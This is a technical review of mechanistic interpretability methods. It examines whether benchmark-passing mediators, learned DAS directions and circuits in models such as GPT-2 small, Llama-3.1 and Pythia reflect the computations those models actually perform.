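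A random source such as 42 + 29 = 71 distinguishes the carry from the tens digit. Like the original sum, it carries a one, so copying the carry should leave the answer at 91, while copying the tens digit changes it to 71. In Llama-3.1, when the sources differed only in the carry, the carry variable appeared to emerge at the last token in the middle layers. With random sources, Mueller and colleagues saw "a total failure" and concluded that the earlier success had probably come from the tens digit. Tests of the two-neuron network had the same weakness, because the account that passed 28 of 32 swaps on all four inputs passed every swap when tested on two carelessly chosen inputs.

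The choice of inputs also limits the claim. MIB's variable track excludes examples on which the model gets the base or the source wrong, so its scores don't measure what happens inside a model when it makes a mistake. On the questions about cities, Llama-3.1 was right 66.5 per cent of the time and Gemma-2 70.5 per cent.

Of the things a benchmark result depends on, the alternatives tested are the easiest to forget. DAS was the best method for finding a city's continent in Llama-3.1 until someone entered a variant that scored nine points higher, although the DAS subspace itself had not changed.

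### How far the SAE result reaches

The same terms apply to the finding that SAE latents are no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues used SAEs from two existing public collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope. These SAEs were trained to reconstruct the activations of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 on general text, not for the benchmark's tasks. The comparison does not cover Qwen-2.5 or GPT-2 small.

The researchers used the hypothesised algorithm to choose the latents, training the mask so that swaps would produce the predicted results. They chose neurons the same way, so comparing latents with neurons is fairer than comparing latents with DAS, which, unlike the SAE, could fit its directions to the variable. But an SAE has many more latents than the state has neurons, and the multiple-choice task had only about a hundred examples for training the mask. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the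 difficulty of choosing the right latents.

The swapping method also put the SAE latents at a disadvantage, because the part of the state that the SAE failed to reproduce always kept its value from the base input. If that part contained some of the information about the answer's position, no choice of latents could transfer that information. This might help explain why, at the best layer of Gemma-2, SAE latents scored 65 per cent for the position while the whole state scored 77 per cent.

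Latents from these SAEs, selected by this mask, were worse units than neurons for variables that people had already thought of. This is strong evidence against the expectation that a general-purpose dictionary would contain a ready-made latent, or a small group of them, for each such variable. Mueller and colleagues note that SAEs had also done poorly against simple baselines in another benchmark, for steering models. MIB does not test whether the latents are useful for discovering variables nobody had hypothesised, which is the main reason for training an SAE.

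### One faithful circuit for two tasks

Circuits depend even more visibly on the choice of inputs. A typical search scores every connection on each example, averages the scores over the dataset and keeps the highest. It always returns a single circuit, even if the model handles different examples in different ways. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the model certainly does handle them differently.

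They used four tasks: the Mary and John task, addition, completing a repeated sequence of names, and "entity binding", in which the model reads which object is in which box and then says what one box contains. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well. For each pair of tasks, they searched for one circuit using 600 examples of the first task, one using 600 of the second, and one using 300 of each. Each circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's connections. They measured faithfulness on 200 new examples of each task, with the same formula as MIB.

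| Tasks A and B, and model | Circuit from A, tested on A and B | Circuit from B, tested on A and B | Circuit from the mixture, tested on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and entity binding, Llama-3.1 | 0.92 and −0.17 | 0.12 and 0.60 | 0.92 and 0.70 |
| Entity binding and sequences, Llama-3.1 | 0.60 and 0.02 | −0.12 and 0.74 | 0.79 and 0.81 |
| Entity binding and sequences, Qwen2.5 | 0.80 and 0.26 | −0.02 and 0.62 | 1.25 and 0.50 |
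| Mary and John, and sequences, GPT-2 small | 0.63 and 0.24 | −0.47 and 0.60 | 0.63 and 0.63 |

The circuit for addition did worse than no circuit at all on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding was nearly useless for addition. The circuit from the mixture of both tasks matched the addition circuit on addition and beat the entity binding circuit on entity binding. In all ten task and model combinations that Rai and colleagues tested with their main search method, the mixed circuits scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. Single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in thirteen of twenty cases.

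The connections in the mixed circuit suggest that the search mostly pooled the two single-task circuits instead of finding a general mechanism that both tasks share. In the mixture of addition and entity binding, 28 per cent of the connections also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the one for addition, 55 per cent only in the one for entity binding, and 2 per cent in neither. The mixed circuit had plenty of room for connections from both, because 5 per cent of the roughly one million connections in Llama-3.1 is about 50,000.

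The effect does not always occur. With a cruder search method, it appeared in seven of nine combinations. In one of the other two, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it largely captured just one task. Rai and colleagues present the effect as something that can happen without the faithfulness score revealing it. That possibility is enough to show that one faithful circuit does not imply one mechanism, although the score accurately measures how well the mixed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

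Researchers wouldn't mix addition and entity binding by accident, but they may unknowingly use a dataset for a single task whose examples the model handles differently. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, for instance with three people instead of two or a passive sentence instead of an active one, and compared circuits from 136 pairs of variants. They counted a circuit as failing on the other variant only if it did worse than that variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test examples could explain. In 43 pairs both circuits worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in seven neither did. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

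The seven mutual failures are the best evidence for different mechanisms within one task. The 86 one-way results are ambiguous, since one mechanism may include the other. All these results also depend on the 5 per cent limit, because any two circuits would agree if they were expanded to include the whole model.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. Within single tasks, the method largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed both ways. For the other pairs, its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses to investigate.

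### What remains after the qualifications

A mediator that passes a benchmark can be used to predict and control the model's behaviour within the tested range. If a subspace for a city's continent has an IIA of 85 per cent, swapping it should produce the predicted answer about 85 per cent of the time on questions like those in the test. Those questions include ones about the city's country or language, whose answers the swap should not change. The range can extend somewhat beyond the examples used to find the mediator. On the Mary and John task, the leading circuit method had the same CMD for GPT-2 small on the public test set and the private one, which uses unfamiliar names and objects.

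A benchmark score doesn't establish how a mediator would do on untested inputs, as the carried one showed, or whether an untested mediator would do as well. Even the mediators that researchers did test may be almost tied. Wang and colleagues found that four attention heads in GPT-2 small carry information about the repeated name, both which name it is and where it stands. To locate these two variables, Mueller and colleagues tried nearly every combination of the four heads. They assigned the name's identity to head 10 of layer 8, with an error of 2.82, although head 9 of layer 7 had an error of 2.80 on its own, because the best overall division assigned that head to the name's position. The scoring doesn't require the best mediator to be the only good one, and a table listing only the winners would leave out close competitors like this.

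Defenders of benchmarks can reply that benchmarks were never meant to show that a mediator is unique. A shared test eliminates bad candidates and shows whether methods are improving, and MIB does both. In its circuit track, one method that selects connections by similarity, without intervening on the model, had a CMD of 0.83 on the Mary and John task with Llama-3.1, worse than the 0.74 for random circuits. Fixed pairs of inputs also make it harder to mistake the tens digit for the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues argue that such clear differences between methods are evidence of real progress in the field.

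The reply is right about elimination, but only for the candidates that were tested. The poor scores for the carried one rule out the particular subspaces, neurons and latents that the researchers tried. The models may still represent the variable, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may store it in a non-linear form.

The argument about progress is harder to assess, because a method can improve its score either by getting better at finding variables that the model uses or by becoming flexible enough to construct the variables itself. Arad and colleagues raise this concern about the non-linear methods that beat DAS, and they ask for further controls to make sure the alignment map isn't learning the variable.

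## Can a mediator pass a causal test without taking part in the computation?

Arad and colleagues' worry about non-linear alignment maps applies even to a single direction found by ordinary DAS. For a swap to change the output as predicted, the swapped part must differ between the base and the source, and changing it must affect the output. A variable that the model uses meets both conditions. But an intervention can also meet them by combining two unrelated parts of the state, one that differs between the base and the source and another that affects the output. It then passes the test even though the network never connects the two.

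### Dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated the problem with a very small network. It turns its input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output equals x. They call the first value causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no connection to the output. They call the second dormant because it would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input. Only the third carries the input to the output.

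Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third value from the source changes the output from 1 to 5. Copying the diagonal direction halfway between the first two values does the same. The source is 4 higher than the base in the first value, which is disconnected, and equal to it in the second, which is dormant. The swap splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each value. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output rises to 2·2 + 1 = 5 because the dormant value is now 2.

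Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The model relies partly on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 supply this information, and heads in later layers read it from the residual stream. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLPs contribute little. Makelov and colleagues still used DAS to train two directions for this information, one in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads, and one in the residual stream after that layer.

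They swapped between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful swap makes the model favour the wrong name. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the gap between the right name's logit and the wrong name's. At 100 per cent the gap is zero, and above that the model favours the wrong name on average.

| Part copied from the source | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
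|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8 | 123.6 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Disconnected part alone | 0 | 13.9 |

Copying the learned MLP direction reduced the gap by 46.7 per cent, but copying the whole MLP state, which contains that direction, increased it by 8 per cent. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of its effect, although that part has no effect on its own. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from every later component, so the researchers instead removed the part that does not affect the three main name-reading heads, which made little difference. The residual-stream direction also pointed roughly the same way as the one those heads are most sensitive to.

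MLPs can contain many misleading directions. In GPT-2 small, the last matrix of an MLP turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neuron space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in any MLP that lies between two components that exchange information through the residual stream. They found one with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which contain no learned information about names.

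### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the term and argues that removing the disconnected part is an unfair test, because a good direction can also fail it. In the three-value network, the third value is obviously the right mediator. But the output depends on the state only through the direction (0, 2, 1), so most of the third value's own direction, (0, 0, 1), counts as disconnected. Swapping along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 per cent of the original effect.

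This result depends on not rescaling the remainder to length one. Researchers normally patch along directions of that length, and rescaling the remainder restores the full change from 1 to 5. (Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling makes the loss worse, but the arithmetic shows that it reduces the loss.) However, rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading diagonal, because in this network the remainder of any direction is a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the good direction does. So the test can't identify the good direction here, with or without rescaling. In GPT-2 small, where the remainder can point in many directions, the test clearly separated the MLP direction from the residual-stream one.

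Wu and colleagues also make the more general point that earlier layers determine how activations vary, and this variation can include directions that don't affect later layers. A faithful direction can therefore have a disconnected part. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why copying the whole MLP failed.

They also doubt that the MLP direction passed any test. Copying it changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in the logit gap can leave the answer unchanged. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong one 0.495, a shift to 0.5025 and 0.4975 halves the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the reduction still matters because several components often contribute to the same task, and three components that each removed half the gap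 would together change the answer.

In another experiment, on the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the model's answers, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even though copying the whole MLP state had almost no effect on the logits. This might explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. But Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction supports only a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

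Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to locate the variable that the model uses when nobody intervenes, so a swap should succeed only if the swapped part belongs to the ordinary computation. Wu and colleagues want an algorithm that predicts how the network behaves under a stated set of interventions. If a dormant pathway responds predictably, they count it as a discovery about the network. The two groups overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

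Makelov and colleagues have the better case about where GPT-2 small ordinarily stores the name's position. If the MLP normally passed this information on, copying its whole state should have transferred at least some of it. Their labels for the three-value network are less well supported because, as they note, rotating its hidden layer makes the diagonal direction take over the role of the third value. A similar rotation in GPT-2 small would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream. Their conclusion therefore treats the architecture's components as the right units, which is reasonable but is itself a choice of decomposition.

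### Parasite features

The dispute left open whether a spurious mediator could score highly on new inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that it can, and that neither of its ingredients has to be disconnected or dormant.

They begin with a thought experiment about an English language model that continues "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". In it, a direction in one of the model's layers controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They then add a neuron to that layer that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But swapping activations along a diagonal between the new neuron and the verb-number direction can turn a difference in gender into a change of verb. With a sentence about a woman as the source, "The man next to the counter" would continue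 with "are". A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

Sutter and colleagues define two kinds of direction. Along a discriminative direction, the state's value is above some threshold for one class of input and below minus that threshold for another. Along a steering direction, a value above a threshold produces one output and a value below minus that threshold produces another. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses the discriminative direction to move the state along the steering direction, even though the model treats the two independently.

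They offer two conditions for independence that they consider sufficient in general, but they do not define it fully. The first is that the directions should concern unrelated properties of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction should not shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output. Calling a feature parasitic therefore takes some judgement about what a competent model would compute.

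The choice of alignment map affects how easily a parasite feature can arise. Under any linear map, swapping one coordinate has the form

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

The map reads the difference between source and base along r and writes it along w. For a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector. If that vector lies at 45 degrees to both the gender neuron and the verb-number direction, the difference of 2 between masculine and feminine moves the verb-number value by only 1. If changing the verb takes a move of 5, the swap fails. A general invertible linear map only has to satisfy r · w = 1. It can read the gender neuron alone and, for every unit it reads, write one unit back to that neuron and 2.5 units to the verb-number direction. The same difference of 2 then moves the verb-number value by 5, and the verb changes.

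Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two classes are far enough apart along the discriminative direction and the variation within each class is small enough. Rotations can't amplify a difference, so they succeed only if the gap between the classes is also large compared with the values the inputs take along the steering direction. Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes parasite features rarer but doesn't rule them out.

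In their experiments, the researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole state, applies a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates and swaps the first of those two. They trained it to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, although every subject in the data was singular. In the language model Pythia-1b, the trained map had a strong effect on new sentences across layers. A rotation's effect was weaker and less consistent.

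Results for two other models were mixed. In Qwen2-1.5b, the flexible map at its best layer increased the probability of the target verb form relative to the other form by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation performed about as well as the flexible map, with factors of about 13 and 12 respectively. The rotation may have found a parasite feature of its own.

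Gender is an implausible control on verb number, but the second task tests a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. DAS had failed to locate this variable reliably in Llama-3.1 8B. With the flexible map at layer 20, swapping the carry gave the predicted answer at least 96.6 per cent of the time.

The method worked just as well when the researchers trained it to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. For example, they could make a missing carry lower the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 88 instead of 81. A model doesn't need a carry worth 3 to add, so success with a carry worth 10 is poor evidence that the model computes that carry in this subspace.

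The geometry of the subspace supports the same conclusion. The researchers moved states to points throughout the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the output at each point. Sums with and without a carry differed in position along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary number agreement, which the model does perform, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs.

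Removing the subspace from Llama-3.1 altogether reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at about 99.1. This is weaker evidence, because other components may compensate for the missing subspace.

Removing the disconnected part of a direction would not reliably expose a parasite feature. A real language model uses the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", so the direction that separates the genders is connected to the output even though it is unrelated to the verb.

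### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

A learned direction can also exaggerate an effect that is partly real. In GPT-2 small, the residual-stream direction for the name's position reduced the logit gap by more than the whole residual stream did, even though the direction is part of that stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) works out when this happens.

Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state. Let w be the gradient, which gives the change in the output per unit of change in each part of the state. To first order, which means treating the output as a linear function of the state, copying the whole state changes the output by w · Δ. Copying only a direction d of length one changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ). If perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and so on together span the state, their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

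(w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + … = w · Δ

The linear two-neuron network, whose output is 2·h1 − h2, has the gradient (2, −1). With (0, 0) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source, the neurons change by (1, 1) and the output rises from 0 to 1. Copying h1 alone raises the output by 2, and copying h2 alone lowers it by 1, so h1 has twice the effect of the two together. To first order, a part raises the output more than the whole does exactly when the rest lowers it. A larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the part isolates a variable more cleanly. It doesn't mean that the part is spurious either, since h1 holds the sum of the inputs and the network uses it.

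Some directions have an even larger effect than h1. The largest possible in this example is about 2.08, for the direction midway between the gradient and the change, and the perpendicular direction contributes about −1.08. Training will move toward this direction if it rewards larger effects. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which falls as the desired answer becomes more probable, so larger effects keep lowering the loss until that probability is close to 1.

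The same formula covers dormant pathways. Suppose the change is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1), so only the first coordinate varies, and only the second affects the output. Copying the whole state doesn't change the output, but copying only the component along the diagonal between the two axes changes it by 0.5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on 90 tasks in fourteen models. They began with the last state before the output, where whole-state patching always gives the total effect of changing the input. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded this total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the total effect, depending on the model. They then changed only the objective, to penalise any departure from the total effect. From the same starting directions, DAS ended a median of 3 per cent away from it.

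The state at one position in a network usually carries only part of the total effect. In six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. For example, in a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9 per cent of the total effect, while copying the DAS direction produced 86 per cent. The direction's effect also fell to 9 per cent when the researchers held all later attention weights fixed, because its extra effect had come mainly from changing how much later positions attended to the verb.

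At 4,300 of these places, DAS had an effect even though patching the whole state, alone or together with another part of the sentence, had no significant effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the total.

Changing the objective also removed most of the excess inside the network, but only when the researchers targeted the whole-state effect of each place. When they targeted the total effect, most of the excess remained, because few places carry the total. As expected, an objective that targets a number produces an effect near that number, so the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the target the researcher chooses.

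### Whole-state patching as a reference

These results change how to interpret CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark that ranks seven methods by the size of their effects on 29 linguistic tasks. DAS came first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the base and source positions, which affected 19 of the tasks. After they fixed this, linear probes and other simple methods came close to whole-state patching on those tasks, but DAS still exceeded it on all of them at each of the five model sizes they reran.

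They then found that, where DAS had scored best in six models, almost all of its lead was an effect that whole-state patching did not produce. CausalGym's own control, which subtracts a method's score on arbitrary labels, supports this reading. By that measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of nine model sizes. So the ranking doesn't show that DAS locates variables better. However, one path that the benchmark had traced through Pythia-1b, for words such as "ever" that depend on an earlier "no", held up.

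Benchmarks that score accuracy, as MIB mostly does, are less affected by this problem, but an excess can still raise a method's accuracy when whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong. When the method and whole-state patching both get every pair right, their accuracy is the same even if one has an inflated effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, either alone or in combination with one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger.
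2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and attribute anything above 1 to the direction that the training objective selected.
3. If the learned direction has a clear effect but whole-state patching does not, don't treat the result as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention held fixed. In the film review, the ratio was 0.97 at the word "sweet" in layer 8 and 8.5 at "cherished" in layer 10, so only the second result would need a warning. The check takes at most five runs of the model per test pair, which is few enough to do routinely.

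However, this check measures only the size of an effect. In the three-value network, the misleading diagonal has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it passes with a ratio of 1. The check also assumes that the predicted output is the source's own answer, which is not true for the carried 1. If the source is 18 + 11, copying its whole state into 27 + 64 should give 29, while copying only its carry should give 81. In such cases, researchers need other controls, like trying to make the carry worth 3.

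### Which rival explanations survive

The checks can rule out a rival mediator that exists only because of the intervention. Whole-state patching supports only the residual stream as the place where GPT-2 small stores the name's position, whereas DAS alone would also support the MLP of layer 8. Whole-state patching also shows that the supposed link between gender and verb number is spurious, because copying the whole state from "the woman" to "the man" would not lead the model to choose a plural verb. The checks also rule out the subspace for the carried one, so that variable has no known location in Llama-3.1.

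Ruling out disconnected and dormant variables doesn't rule out rival accounts that divide the same working parts of a network in different ways. In the linear two-neuron network, one account uses the sum and difference of the inputs and another uses the inputs themselves. All four variables vary with the input and affect the output, so none is disconnected or dormant. Comparing each account with the network's whole state doesn't help either, because both accounts describe the same whole state.

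More than one direction can match the whole-state effect exactly. With the gradient (2, −1) and the change (1, 1), swapping the whole state alters the output by 1, and so does swapping along either the direction of the change or the direction of the gradient, which are about 72 degrees apart. These are the only two directions that match in two dimensions, but a state with hundreds of dimensions generally has a continuous range of them.

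## Does one behaviour have one circuit?

Researchers often refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, which implies that the network has only one. Checking this requires looking for alternatives, and in a very small network researchers can find all of them.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers searched them for explanations in two different orders.

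They first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. One network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

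They started with algorithms, taking two formulas for XOR and searching the same network for groups of neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. After excluding mappings that were only narrower versions of others, they found 159 with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, including some for each formula.

A list of 24 interpretations of one circuit, from another XOR network, shows how the same neuron can be given different labels. One neuron in the second layer has its lowest activation when both inputs are true, a higher one when both are false and its highest when exactly one is true. To label it as a logic gate, the researcher has to choose a threshold above which an activation counts as "true". The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is 0.777 and "exactly one", which is XOR itself, if the threshold is 0.987. Either label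 can be part of a correct formula for the whole circuit.

Many of the 24 interpretations differ much less than this. Three of them differ only in their label for that neuron, which the output gate ignores, so their formula is identical. The totals are therefore higher than the number of explanations that differ in substance. But a researcher who reads the neuron as "not both" and one who reads it as "exactly one" disagree about where the network finishes computing XOR.

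The totals are too low in other ways. When interpreting circuits, Méloux and colleagues considered only gates located in single neurons, not gates spread over several. When they studied networks of different sizes, they also skipped circuits that used 70 per cent or more of the components, because there were too many to check.

Even so, the median number of explanations rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, it rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers looked for circuits first, and from 8 to 3,700 when they looked for algorithms first. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping.

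Training a network on several logic gates at once instead reduced the number of explanations. The number fell as the gates increased to four, then did not change significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected a network trained on more gates to use its neurons more efficiently. The result gives some reason to hope that language models, which learn many tasks, allow fewer rival explanations than the XOR networks do.

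The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate the circuits in the whole network, but its last few layers were as small as the XOR networks, so they enumerated the circuits there and found 3,209 valid ones. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit of this kind or at least 3,209.

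In these experiments, choosing the smallest explanation did not narrow the many candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues also question why one extra neuron should be enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Language models have far too many circuits to list, and the usual search methods return only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed a search method to look for alternatives.

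The method gives each connection e in the model an adjustable number, l(e), which a function σ converts into a value between 0 and 1. The higher this value, the more likely the search is to keep the connection. Training adjusts the numbers to minimise a loss with four parts:

loss = fidelity + λ₁ · sparsity + λ₂ · completeness + λ₃ · overlap

The fidelity term is low when the circuit does the task by itself, with all other connections carrying zero. The sparsity term is the average of σ(l(e)) over all connections, so it is low for small circuits. The completeness term is low when the rest of the model fails without the circuit. The overlap term is the addition by Chen, Jin and colleagues:

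overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l(e)), summed over connections in earlier circuits

Here |E| is the number of connections in the model, and the λs weight the terms. Each search is therefore penalised for reusing a connection that an earlier search selected. The researchers call the results "sheaves" instead of circuits because they work without any input from the rest of the model.

Chen, Jin and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2 small that both chose the right name in all the Mary and John sentences. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The model has 32,491 connections by Wu and Barez's count in *Query Circuits* (2026), so two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46, about half the actual overlap. Without the penalty, two searches that differed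 only in their random seeds found circuits that overlapped by 18.5 per cent.

The researchers then ran the search twenty times. The resulting circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 appeared in all twenty circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core.

That conclusion is too strong. Counting only connections found in all twenty circuits is a strict test, because it excludes even a connection found in nineteen. Random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. More importantly, the researchers found that a core of 11 connections, obtained by intersecting the circuits, scored over 90 per cent by itself. The circuits therefore share a small circuit that can do most of the task, although they look almost unrelated. Chen, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the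 hundreds of other connections in each may be partly noise.

### A circuit with three connections

Within this core, they found a circuit of three connections that scored 86.7 per cent. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 of layer 10, and then to the output.

This route is surprising because Wang and colleagues had classified that head as lowering the score of the names it attends to, and in the full model it works against the right answer. The three connections carry no information about where to attend, so the head presumably attends equally to every token. It would then lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's only once, leaving the right name ahead. If so, the circuit gets the answer by a shortcut that the full model does not rely on.

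Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not essential. Removing any one of them from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. This is puzzling because the connections form a chain, so cutting one should break it as completely as cutting two. When the researchers barred the search from using all three, it found no circuit that scored above 80 per cent. It found one once they separated the sentences by the order of the names.

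But separating the sentences makes the task easier. If the repeated name always comes second in the opening clause, the right answer is always the first name, so a circuit can pass by copying whichever name comes first. The experiment therefore shows only that the model can do this simpler task without the three connections, and circuits for the original task may still need them.

### An argument from counting

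Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each connection adds a fixed amount to the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits, a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. There are so many possible circuits that some must then have nearly the same effect.

For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose a circuit of 10 connections from 20. If each connection adds between −1 and 1 to the gap, every sum lies between −10 and 10. Rounding to the nearest hundredth leaves only 2,001 possible sums, so an average of about 92 circuits share each one. Two circuits with nearly the same sum will give the same answer, unless the right answer leads by a tiny margin. The researchers prove that when enough circuits share a sum, at least two of them must have few connections in common.

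The guarantee weakens as the test becomes more demanding. With a second sentence, two circuits have to match on two sums instead of one. About four million pairs of sums are possible, which is more than the number of circuits, so no two circuits have to match on both. GPT-2 small has far more circuits than this example, but researchers also test it on many sentences.

The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. It treats the effects of connections as additive, but the circuits leave out more than 95 per cent of the model's connections, and the effect of such a large change is unlikely to be the sum of many small effects. The counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and the theorem separately assumes that they agree with the full model. The argument makes it plausible that GPT-2 has many circuits for one task, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

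### Different circuits that do the same job

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* leaves open whether circuits with different connections work differently. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the correct next word was the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from less common to very common, or from a mixture of all four.

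The researchers ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits. Their method, ACDC, tests one connection at a time. It replaces the connection's value with its value on a prompt without the repetition, and drops the connection if the model's output hardly changes.

In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped by only 37 per cent on average, which made them look specialised, but two circuits for the same band overlapped by only 39 per cent.

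The circuits also worked on each other's inputs. On average, a circuit scored only two or three percentage points lower on the other conditions than on its own. In the largest model, however, circuits for the two less common bands scored 92.1 per cent on the more common words, while circuits for the more common words scored 71.7 per cent on the less common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the circuits for less common words being larger. In support, they note that neither the size difference nor the asymmetry appeared consistently in a second task, where the models chose between "is" and "are".

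The connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions formed a poor circuit alone. In the largest model, they recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. But the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent in every model with more than 70 million parameters. The intersection of many circuits can therefore be very small even when most of them share nearly all the connections they need.

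The shared connections also matched a known mechanism. An early attention head records the token before each position, and a later one, called an induction head, uses that record to find the earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed. In the 410-million-parameter model, seven of the eight induction heads belonged to the core found in all conditions. This match is better evidence of a common mechanism than accuracy, which only measures the result.

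Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94 per cent of the time. This result adds little, because they report it for the best layer, which was usually near the end of the model, where patching the whole state transfers almost any answer.

### Could the test have found two mechanisms?

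A method that never detects different mechanisms would also produce these results. To check for this, Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether a small transformer should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of ten transformers learned both rules. In six of those seven, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not memory, and disabling MLPs did the reverse.

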